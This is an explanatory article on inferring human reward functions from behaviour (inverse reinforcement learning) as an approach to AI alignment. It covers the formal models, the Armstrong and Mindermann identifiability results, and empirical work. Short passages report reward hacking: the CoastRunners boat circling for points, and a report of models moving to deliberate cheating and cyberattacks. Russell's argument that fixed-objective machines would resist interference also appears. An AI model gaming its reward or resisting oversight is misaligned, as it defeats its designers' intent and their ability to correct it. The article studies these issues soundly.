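# Inferring human preferences from behaviour as a route to AI alignment

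## What it means to infer a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent can be a person, an animal or a program. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program receives a goal in the form of numerical rewards and learns, largely by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can. IRL is called inverse because it starts with the behaviour and infers the rewards.

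The field of AI alignment aims to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, but nobody knows how to write human values down as a formula. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) offers a possible way round this obstacle. People act on their values, so a machine might observe their behaviour, infer the reward function it serves, and pursue that. But people also make mistakes, some of them systematic, so the same behaviour can come from one goal pursued well or another pursued badly. Most of the disagreement about the proposal is over whether a machine could tell which.

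### The decision process

Nearly all work on IRL describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function τ, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

A state s contains everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next. For someone at home in the evening it might include the time, the contents of the fridge and how hungry they are. When the agent takes an action a, the transition function gives the probability τ(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. The word "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The reward function gives a number R(s, a, s′) to each step. The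 discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay: at γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later and for 0.81 if it comes two steps later. The agent's goal is a high expected value of the total

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent takes action a in state s, for every action and state.

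Some human choices do not fit this set-up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* gives the example of a person who would rather have one apple today than two tomorrow, but would rather have two apples in 51 days than one in 50. No single value of γ produces both choices, because a constant discount factor reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for every day of delay.

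To judge an action, one has to look past its immediate reward. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ τ(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

The Q-value of an action is the reward of the next step plus the discounted Q-value of the best action available after it. Suppose that cooking a pot of soup means an hour of tedious work tonight (reward −1) and a good dinner tomorrow (reward 2), while doing nothing brings 0 on both days. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, cooking has a Q-value of −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, so it is better than doing nothing. An observer who ignored tomorrow's reward would wrongly conclude that the person enjoys the work.

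With finitely many states and actions, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, and an agent that always takes an action with the highest Q-value follows an optimal policy. A reward function therefore determines the best behaviour, apart from ties. Calculating that behaviour can take a lot of computation, because dividing each of d continuous quantities into N levels produces N^d states. Many IRL methods have to repeat this calculation for every candidate reward function they try.

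### The inverse problem

In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) proposed inferring a reward function from behaviour. Rudolf Kalman had already studied a related problem in control engineering in 1964, when he examined how to recover the objective behind a controller for a simple class of linear systems. The AI literature adopted the formulation from Ng and Russell (2000), who defined the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process.

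Rawat and Rust (2026), in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, quote two reasons for inferring a reward function from behaviour. The first is that reinforcement learning might be a model of how humans and animals learn, in which case scientists would want to know what rewards a given animal is pursuing. The second is that engineers need a reward function to train a capable machine, and some tasks are much easier to demonstrate than to specify. For example, Parr (2024), in the lecture *Learning From Observing Behavior*, asks what a person is optimising when they ride a bicycle, which few cyclists could express as a formula.

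Ng and Russell worked out the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, then gave three algorithms for choosing one. Two require the complete policy. One of these handles a table of rewards over a finite set of states, and the other handles a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, which can cover infinitely many states. The third algorithm needs only a finite set of recorded sequences of states and actions, which is what an observer of real behaviour would have.

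All three run into what Ng and Russell call degeneracy. A reward that is the same everywhere, such as zero, makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with anything an agent could do. Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin, which turns the search into a linear programme that a computer can solve efficiently. They presented this as a heuristic. A wide margin is a convenient way to pick a single reward function, but it gives no particular reason to think that function is the agent's own. The remaining ambiguity matters most when the inferred reward is used in a new setting.

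How much this matters depends on what the reward function is for. Skalse and Abate point out that an engineer who only wants a robot to copy a skill can accept a reward function that misrepresents the demonstrator's motives, as long as the robot does the right thing. Alignment requires knowing what the person prefers, so the reward function has to represent their motives correctly. This is much harder to achieve than correct behaviour, and harder to check.

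### Revealed preference

Economists had been working on a simpler version of the question since the 1930s. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice and to drop all reference to pleasure or other states of mind. If a shopper takes X when Y was on offer, X is by definition "revealed preferred" to Y. This definition works only if the shopper's choices are consistent. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference requires at least that someone who chooses X over Y never chooses Y over X when both are available again. In 1967 Sydney Afriat established which records of purchases could have come from a consumer who maximises a utility function, the economists' counterpart of a reward function. Roughly, they are the records in which revealed preferences never form a cycle.

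Even this modest programme needs information beyond the choices themselves. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Erna, a dinner guest, politely declines an apple because it is the last piece of fruit in the basket. She would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. Formally, her choices violate the weak axiom, since she picks nothing over an apple in one case and an apple over nothing in the other, but they make sense to anyone who knows about table manners. An observer can remove the violation by treating "taking the last apple" as a separate option, but this requires knowledge of manners that Erna's choices don't provide.

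Most economists never fully accepted Samuelson's view. The more common view now is that preferences are states of mind and that choices are evidence about them. Amartya Sen pointed out in 1977 that people choose out of habit, tradition and moral commitment as well as for their own good. A preference can therefore be defined as whatever lies behind a person's choice or as their judgement about their own welfare, but it cannot reliably be both. A machine that had correctly inferred what lies behind someone's choices would still not have inferred what they judge to be good for them.

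Revealed preference originally dealt with single choices from a list of options. Dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics that uses the same decision processes as IRL, extended it to choices with long-run consequences. Rawat and Rust, who helped found that branch, describe how the two literatures developed separately and arrived at nearly the same equations. Economists mostly use their methods to predict how people will respond to untried policies. One team, for instance, used data gathered under Denmark's very high tax on new cars to estimate Danish car owners' preferences, then computed what the same people would do under other taxes. Machine learning now also draws on the older revealed-preference tradition. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), for example, treats revealed-preference methods as one way of doing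 IRL.

### Why every inference needs a behavioural model

A person's behaviour depends on their skill, knowledge and bad habits as well as their reward function. A behavioural model is an assumed rule that turns a reward function into a policy, including any mistakes the person makes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this rule a planner and write it as a function p that maps a reward function R to a policy π, so that p(R) = π.

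Probability theory shows where the rule enters. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that R is the person's reward function, given their policy, is proportional to P(R), the probability it had beforehand, times P(π | R), the probability of seeing that policy if R were correct. Armstrong and Mindermann expand the second factor:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum runs over all the behavioural models the observer considers, and P(p) is the prior probability of each model. Until someone specifies these priors, P(π | R) is undefined and the inference cannot begin.

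A driver goes home every day by the long road although a shortcut exists. Either she likes the scenery or she wants to get home fast. The observer considers two behavioural models, one in which she knows about the shortcut and one in which she does not. If she likes the scenery, she takes the long road under both models, so the probability of the observed behaviour is 1. If she wants speed, she takes the long road only when she does not know about the shortcut, so the probability equals the weight the observer gives to the second model. The daily drives favour scenery by ten to one if that weight is 0.1, but by only 1.1 to one if it is 0.9. Watching her take the same road for another month changes neither ratio. The observer needs other evidence to set the weight, such as asking her or knowing whether she owns a map.

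Every method for inferring a reward function assumes some model of how the agent chooses its actions, even if that model is left unstated. Ng and Russell's original algorithms assume that the agent plans without mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observation can never determine how much weight to give each possible model, even when combined with a general preference for simple explanations. Their result is the basis of the most serious objection to the whole approach.

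In practice, researchers pick a simple model of how human preferences produce behaviour and hope that it is close enough. A complete model would mean answering many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology, as Skalse and Abate remark. They find that most IRL algorithms use one of three models, and *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) identifies the same three as the popular ones.

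### The three standard models

**Perfect optimality.** The agent only ever takes the best available action:

π(a | s) > 0 only if Q(s, a) = max_b Q(s, b)

Ng and Russell assume that the agent always acts optimally. This assumption is easy to work with but very brittle. A single mistake has probability zero under the agent's true reward function, so an observer who sees one must reject that function.

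**Boltzmann rationality.** The agent takes better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their value:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows its behaviour approaches optimality. (Skalse and Abate call β a temperature. Lecturers such as Brown, in *Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences*, call it an inverse temperature, which matches physics, where a higher temperature means more disorder.) Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir brought this model into IRL in 2007. Their method, Bayesian IRL, starts from a prior over reward functions and draws samples from the posterior given the observed behaviour, rather than returning a single reward function.

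The formula depends only on the product of β and the Q-values. Doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so an observer cannot tell from behaviour whether a person cares a lot and chooses sloppily or cares half as much and chooses twice as precisely. In the closely related models that *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) studies, the usual response is to fix the noise parameter at 1 and express all rewards in the resulting units.

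**Maximal causal entropy.** Here the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable:

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( R(s_t, a_t, s_t+1) + α H(π(s_t)) ) ]

H is entropy, a measure of randomness: 0 for an agent certain to take one particular action, and log 2, about 0.69, for one that tosses a coin between two. The weight α sets the size of the bonus. The policy that maximises this total again has the exponential form,

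π(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s, b)/α)

but with a "soft" Q-value in place of the ordinary one. The soft version satisfies a Bellman equation in which a smoothed maximum, α log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s′, b)/α), replaces the plain maximum over next actions.

Maximal causal entropy agents differ from Boltzmann-rational ones in how they value the future. A Boltzmann-rational agent rates each action as if it would act perfectly afterwards, even though it will keep making errors. A maximal causal entropy agent takes its own future randomness into account. With α = 1, a state that offers two options worth 0 each has a smoothed maximum of 0.69, whereas a state with only one such option has 0, so the agent favours states with more than one good option. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several connections. A perfect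 planner would take the faster route, but someone who knows that they sometimes miss trains may well go direct, so the model is a fairly plausible picture of a person of limited ability.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the model to decide which policy an observer should believe when, as is normal, many are compatible with a record of behaviour. Among the distributions that match the record's average features, such as miles driven on motorways, the method chooses the one with the highest entropy because it assumes the least beyond those averages. The resulting weights on the features give the reward function. When applied to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, the method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths held back from training.

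The 2008 version measured the entropy of whole sequences of events. This mixes chance in the environment with the agent's choices, and the resulting agent takes too many risks when outcomes are uncertain. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by counting only the randomness in the agent's actions. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains that "causal" means each action depends on the states up to that moment and not on anything later.

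Economists derived the same choice probabilities without assuming that people make mistakes. In the dynamic discrete choice models that Rawat and Rust survey, a person always picks the best option, but which option is best depends partly on passing wants or circumstances that the observer cannot see. If those hidden influences follow a particular bell-like distribution, the person's choices look random to the observer, with exactly the probabilities given by the maximal causal entropy formula. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about entropy for its own sake, and their reading is the more natural one for an economist. But choice data cannot show whether the apparent randomness comes from mistakes or hidden reasons, because both readings predict the same choices. The difference matters for a machine meant to help people, because it should correct their mistakes but not interfere with choices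 they make for private reasons.

### Cake and soup

For example, someone might choose between cake and soup on four days and pick cake on three. The observer considers two hypotheses. Under the first, the person values cake at 1 and soup at 0, and under the second, the values are reversed. Today's dinner has no effect on tomorrow's options, so the Q-values of the two dishes differ by 1 under either hypothesis.

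The assumption of perfect optimality fails here because it gives both hypotheses a probability of zero. Under either one, the person would never pick the dish they value less. The assumption allows only reward functions that assign the two dishes equal reward.

Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 copes better. Under the first hypothesis, the probability of cake on any given day is e/(e + 1) = 0.731, and that of soup is 0.269. Under the second hypothesis the two numbers change places. (Maximal causal entropy with α = 1 gives the same figures, since there is no future to plan for.) Three cakes and one soup, in the order they occurred, then have these probabilities:

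| Hypothesis | Calculation | Probability of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Cake 1, soup 0 | 0.731³ × 0.269 | 0.105 |
| Cake 0, soup 1 | 0.269³ × 0.731 | 0.014 |

The ratio between them after four days is e², or about 7.4, because each day with cake multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by e and each day with soup divides them by e. If the observer initially thought the hypotheses equally likely, the probability that the person values cake more is now 7.4/8.4 = 0.88.

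That figure depends as much on β as on the dinners. In general, the ratio is e to the power 2β. An observer who assumed the person chose very erratically, with β = 0.1, would end up at 0.55 and have learned almost nothing, while one who assumed the person chose carefully, with β = 3, would end up above 0.99.

But no positive value of β would make the observer favour soup. In a choice like this one, with no later consequences, Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy both give the more valued dish a probability above one half. Both models allow mistakes, but only as the less likely outcome. They do not fit a person who prefers soup but eats cake three times out of four because the cake is on the counter and the soup needs cooking. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes of this kind throw the inference off. More data would only make the observer more confident in the wrong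 answer. After forty days in the same proportion, thirty of cake and ten of soup, the odds for cake would be e²⁰, or nearly 500 million to one. The observer would not notice the error, because the first hypothesis predicts cake on 73% of days and the person eats it on 75%.

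## The case for learning goals from behaviour

Supporters of IRL accept that people make mistakes. Their case rests mostly on serious flaws in the two obvious alternatives, which are for engineers to write down a capable machine's goal or for the machine to copy what people do. Inferring the goal from behaviour might avoid those flaws.

Stuart Russell, whose 1998 paper proposed learning goals from behaviour, is the leading advocate of the approach. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers specify an objective and build a machine that pursues it as well as it can. This works for chess, where the rules define winning. Russell argues that in the real world, people are very unlikely to be able to specify human objectives completely and correctly. A sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective would also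 tend to acquire resources and resist interference, because both help it achieve its objective, even if that objective is wrong.

Russell set out the three principles of his alternative in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) likened the principles to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, though "with less naivete".

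The uncertainty matters only if the machine can learn more. Suppose a robot clearing an attic finds a box of old letters. It gives a 95% chance that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 1, and a 5% chance that the owner treasures them, in which case throwing them out costs 10. If the robot can never find out, it should throw them away, since the expected value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. It then acts just like a machine with a fixed objective, namely the average of the two possibilities. But if watching the owner sort a similar box would settle the question, the expected value of watching first is 0.95, because the robot keeps the letters in the cases where they matter. Russell locates the main difference between his model and the standard one in this flow of information from people to machines while the machines are running. (He would also let people teach the machine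 deliberately, in what he calls assistance games.)

### What goes wrong with written goals

The standard example of a badly written goal comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play it. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect that aim. The program found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the program still scored 20% more on average than human players.

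The program successfully learned to maximise its reward, but the researchers had rewarded something that usually goes with racing well instead of racing well itself. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student of Russell's, connects such failures to Goodhart's law in Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences* (2018), a podcast interview. The law holds that a metric stops being a good metric once people make it their objective. Hadfield-Menell expects any objective that an engineer can program directly to be only a correlate of what people want. In his example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and gravel to reach gold. The robot then meets a kind of terrain the designer never thought of, for which the reward function provides no sensible guidance.

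Engineers still have this problem ten years after the boat race. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that machine learning models have moved on from simple exploits to deliberate cheating and coordinated autonomous cyberattacks. More capable models find more sophisticated exploits, but the evidence is mixed on whether they look for exploits more often.

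OpenAI's first suggestion for the boat was to learn from demonstrations. The vast majority of people would try to complete the course, so a program that imitated them would too.

### What goes wrong with copying

The simplest kind of imitation is to record what a person does in each situation and train a program to do the same. This would probably have been enough for CoastRunners. It works less well when situations rarely repeat. Abbeel and Ng (2004) point out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a car cannot safely retrace an expert's path down a motorway, because the traffic is different every time. A copied policy also contains the expert's mistakes, and nothing marks them as mistakes.

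A reward function promises to do better on both counts. Consider someone who cycles to work along a busy road because she has never heard of the canal path. A program that copied her would take the busy road. A program that knew she wanted a quick and safe journey, and had a map, could take the canal path instead, and could plan a route after she moved house. Armstrong and Mindermann, who are critics of IRL, agree that a reward function is often preferable to a copied policy when the machine must outperform people, work in new environments or be open to inspection. (Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has objected that outperforming people this way requires a correct model of their mistakes.)

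Reward functions can also be much shorter than policies. One of Abbeel and Ng's test environments was a grid of 128 by 128 cells, so a complete policy had to specify an action for each of 16,384 cells. The reward depended only on which of 64 large blocks the agent was in, and most blocks had a reward of zero. Abbeel and Ng call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They present this as a presupposition of reinforcement learning as a whole, not as something they tested.

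### Early successes: driving and helicopters

Abbeel and Ng's method, apprenticeship learning, assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as which lane a car is in and whether it has just hit something. If φ(s) is the list of features of state s and w is the list of weights, then R(s) = w · φ(s). The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect to collect:

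μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ]

The expected total reward of a policy is then simply w · μ(π). The learner estimates the expert's feature expectations from demonstrations and proceeds as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the collection.
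4. Repeat the last two steps until no weights give the expert a margin of more than a small number ε.

At that point a suitable mixture of the policies has feature expectations within ε of the expert's, so it earns within ε of what the expert does for any weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Abbeel and Ng proved that the procedure always reaches this point, and gave a limit on how many rounds it needs.

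They tested it first on the grid, where each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. The expert was a program that followed the optimal policy, so they could score the learner against the true reward. The learner came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A program that repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen one, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more.

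The second test used a driving simulator, in which one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The learner reproduced each style, as judged by eye and by feature expectations. In the nice style, the researcher and the learned policy both spent 60% of the time in the right-hand lane, and the researcher had no collisions while the policy had almost none.

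The same approach then worked on real aircraft. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) had a pilot fly a radio-controlled helicopter, then used the flights to learn a model of how it moved and a reward function. Their controller was the first to complete four aerobatic manoeuvres autonomously, including a forward flip and a sideways roll. By 2008 such helicopters flew aerobatics as well as an expert pilot, and often better. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) added "chaos", which many pilots consider the hardest manoeuvre. The controller had no example of chaos to copy, because the pilot had demonstrated only flips on the spot.

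These results support two of the claims made for reward functions, that a machine can pursue a goal better than its teacher did and that it can go beyond what it was shown. But in this task, the engineers could see whether the helicopter flew well without knowing what the pilot cared about.

### Early successes: taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues, who introduced the maximum entropy method in 2008, applied IRL to people doing their ordinary work. They collected GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which they described by road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. They inferred one set of preferences for all the drivers from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their starting points and destinations.

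The method's success rate of nearly 80% is the average share of a route's distance that it predicted correctly (78.8%). It got at least 90% of the distance right on 53% of trips. Assuming that every driver took the fastest route gave 72.4% and 43% on these two measures, and a Boltzmann-rational model gave 77.3% and 50%. The inferred preferences therefore improved the predictions, but the fastest-route assumption alone accounted for most of the accuracy.

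Ziebart and colleagues checked their predictions against the roads drivers took, not against what the drivers said about their priorities. Their mathematical guarantee also covers only performance. If the learner's feature expectations match the drivers' and the reward depends only on the listed features, the learner performs as well as the drivers, whatever the drivers' actual weights are. This is reassuring for anyone who wants a good route planner, but the planner can perform just as well with the wrong weights.

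### Inferring values in 2026

Researchers have recently tried to infer something closer to what people ordinarily mean by values. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) describe a program that first learns what each value means in a given setting, for instance that "sustainability" on the road means burning less fuel. It then infers from an agent's choices how much weight the agent puts on each value.

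They illustrate the weights with two car routes. The route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A traveller who cares twice as much about efficiency gives the city route 2 × −1.8 − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway 2 × −2.1 − 1.2 = −5.4. She therefore takes the motorway, even though it is slower, and an observer who concluded from this that she cares more about sustainability would be wrong.

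Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents whose weights they had chosen. In one simulation, a firefighter in a burning high-rise acted on two values, professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving lives at all costs). The program learned what the values meant from 10,000 pairs of action sequences, each pair labelled with a number for how much better one sequence served a value than the other. It then recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters to within 0.002.

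The other simulation used 714 road segments from Shanghai and three values: sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (short travel time). Ten simulated drivers each chose the best routes for the weights they gave these values. The learned policies chose the same routes as the drivers from every starting point, apart from ties. But the inferred weights were often wrong, as these four drivers show. Weights are listed in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency, and the last column shows how often the inferred weights picked the route the driver would prefer from a random pair.

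| Driver's true weights | Inferred weights | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 0.286, 0.667, 0.047 | 99.6% |

The second driver does not care about sustainability at all, but the program gave sustainability a weight of 0.148. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that roads that save fuel also tend to save time, so several combinations of weights lead to the same routes.

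The conditions were also easier than in real life. The program started with a list of the values that mattered, and the agents pursued those values without systematic mistakes. The program also worked from the agents' complete policies instead of a sample of their behaviour. The same group has tested a similar method on real data about one-off choices, but not yet on real sequences of decisions.

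### Copying someone and knowing what they want

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a reward function that is enough to imitate any deterministic policy. It gives 1 whenever the agent does what the person would have done, and 0 otherwise. If a driver misses her motorway exit every Friday, this function rewards missing the exit as if that were her goal. A machine that maximised it would imitate her perfectly without learning where she was trying to go.

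Abbeel and Ng warned that their algorithm may never recover the expert's true reward, and their guarantee requires only that the learner's feature expectations match the expert's. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post comparing their method with a later proposal for imitating people, treats the inferred reward as a classifier that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from the learner's attempts. In one demonstration from Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The reward weights behind the learned policy were −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right. The driver had entered neither lane, so the data gave no reason to think that he disliked the right lane nearly twice as much as the left.

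Good imitation is therefore only weak evidence that the inferred reward function is the person's own. It does rule out some candidates. The taxi data, for example, count against the idea that drivers care only about speed. But a successful prediction is evidence for one reward function over another only if the other predicts worse, and in the Shanghai simulation the wrong weights predicted the drivers' chosen routes perfectly.

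The error would matter if a faster route burned enough extra fuel. Suppose a new road saves the second driver one unit of time but burns four more units of fuel, with no difference in comfort. By his true weights the road is worth taking, since he gains 0.67 from the time saved and doesn't care about fuel. By the inferred weights he gains 0.447 but loses 4 × 0.148 = 0.592, so a machine acting on his behalf would refuse it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues could spot the wrong weights because they had set the true ones. With a real driver, they would have had no true weights to check against and could not have detected the error from the routes alone.

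## The view that behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

The goals of the simulated drivers in Shanghai were hard to infer even though the drivers made no systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that if an observer does not know what mistakes a person makes, anything the person does is compatible with any goal. They argue that preferring simple explanations, the usual scientific remedy, does not help. In their view, no IRL method, however powerful, will find a person's reward function without built-in assumptions about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake.

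### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R) of a behavioural model and a reward function. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. To keep the notation simple, the person takes one definite action in each situation. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer has to work out which compatible pair describes the person.

The observer in this set-up knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. Further watching would therefore add nothing. Real observers know far less, which makes the result stronger.

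For every policy π and every reward function R, some behavioural model p satisfies p(R) = π (Theorem 1). The proof uses the model p that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

For example, a man who waters his tomatoes every evening may want them to die, if he would water them whatever he wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann call their own proof trivial, and nobody would believe this explanation of the watering. But the reasons for rejecting it come from general knowledge about people and tomatoes, which even a complete record of what he did each evening would not contain.

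Some ambiguity remains even when an agent is perfectly rational, but observers can reduce it by watching the agent in many environments. That may not work here, because the man's policy already specifies what he would do in every garden he might own, and the odd reading fits his behaviour in all of them.

### Cake and soup again

The person who ate cake on three days out of four seemed to value cake more, with a probability of 0.88, on the assumption of Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. Suppose instead that this person usually gives in to temptation. They pick the dish they value less 73.1% of the time and the dish they value more 26.9% of the time. The record of three cakes and one soup then has these probabilities:

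| Hypothesis | Calculation | Probability of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Cake 1, soup 0 | 0.269³ × 0.731 | 0.014 |
| Cake 0, soup 1 | 0.731³ × 0.269 | 0.105 |

The two probabilities have changed places, so the same four dinners now give a probability of 0.88 that the person values soup more. (If the person values cake more, this model makes soup the temptation. That is odd, but only to someone who already knows about cake and soup.)

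The observer cannot use the data to choose between the two models either. The record has a probability of 0.105 whether the person is a Boltzmann-rational cake lover or a soup lover who gives in to temptation. If the observer starts with a weight of 0.2 on the temptation model, the probability that the person values cake more is 0.73 after four dinners and 0.8 after forty in the same proportion. It then stays there, because 0.8 is the weight the observer gave to Boltzmann rationality at the start.

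### What a wrong guess could cost

Perhaps a machine could find a policy that is fairly safe whatever the person wants. To examine this, Armstrong and Mindermann use regret, the reward a policy π loses compared with the best possible policy:

Reg(π, R)(s) = V\*_R(s) − V^π_R(s)

Here V^π_R(s) is the expected total reward from state s under π, and V\*_R(s) is the highest total that any policy can achieve. They borrow a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2017 for machines with corrupted reward signals. For every policy π that the machine might follow,

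max_R Reg(π, R)(s) ≥ ½ max_π′,R Reg(π′, R)(s)

The right-hand side is half the greatest regret possible for any policy under any reward function. So whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half that maximum under some reward function it cannot rule out.

This follows from the fact that if R is a possible reward function, so is −R. Let R be the reward function with the greatest possible regret, and let V^min_R be the lowest total any policy gets under it. Then

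Reg(π, R) + Reg(π, −R) = (V\*_R − V^π_R) + (V^π_R − V^min_R) = V\*_R − V^min_R

The sum is the worst-case regret, so at least one of the two terms must be half of it or more.

With a single dinner, serving a dish worth −1 when the other is worth 1 loses 2 units of value. A machine that always serves cake could lose 2, while one that tosses a coin loses 1 on average, and no policy has a lower worst-case expected loss. The bound applies only to the worst case and does not show how likely that case is. Anyone with good reason to think that the person likes cake can ignore the possibility that they hate it, but by Theorem 1 that reason cannot come from behaviour alone.

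### Why simplicity does not settle it

Such results, which computer scientists call No Free Lunch theorems, do not usually prevent learning. No data can rule out that gravity will reverse next Tuesday, but that hypothesis is more complicated than its rivals, which seems reason enough to ignore it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether the same preference for simplicity, known as Occam's razor, would pick out the right pair.

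They measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a given programming language, that outputs a description of the object. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million random digits have high complexity because a program can hardly do better than list them. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an object's probability.

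Some pairs fit a policy perfectly but explain nothing about it. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate and give three:

| Behavioural model | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what they do |
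| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Hates everything they do, and always does it |

The person never makes a mistake under the indifferent and greedy pairs, but makes one at every step under the anti-greedy pair. The greedy pair's reward function is the one under which missing the motorway exit was the driver's goal.

By Proposition 7, all three degenerate pairs are among the simplest pairs compatible with the policy. The proof starts with a program for the simplest compatible pair, (p, R). Applying p to R gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, these lines define a function that returns 1 if an action matches the policy and 0 if it doesn't, and a loop that finds the highest-scoring action. If such additions take at most c bits, no degenerate pair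 is more than c bits longer than the simplest pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann's Proposition 8 is about opposite explanations of the same behaviour. They define the negative of a behavioural model p by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p does under one goal what p would do under the opposite goal. If (p, R) fits the policy π, then (−p, −R) fits it too, because −p(−R) = p(R) = π, and the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c. For example, the soup lover who gives in to temptation is exactly the Boltzmann-rational cake lover with both signs reversed. The correct explanation of a person's behaviour and its reverse are therefore about equally simple.

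Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still ranks the indifferent pair near the top, because that pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the behavioural model and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs. But one could use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest, and so divide the complexity between the model and the reward function in any proportion.

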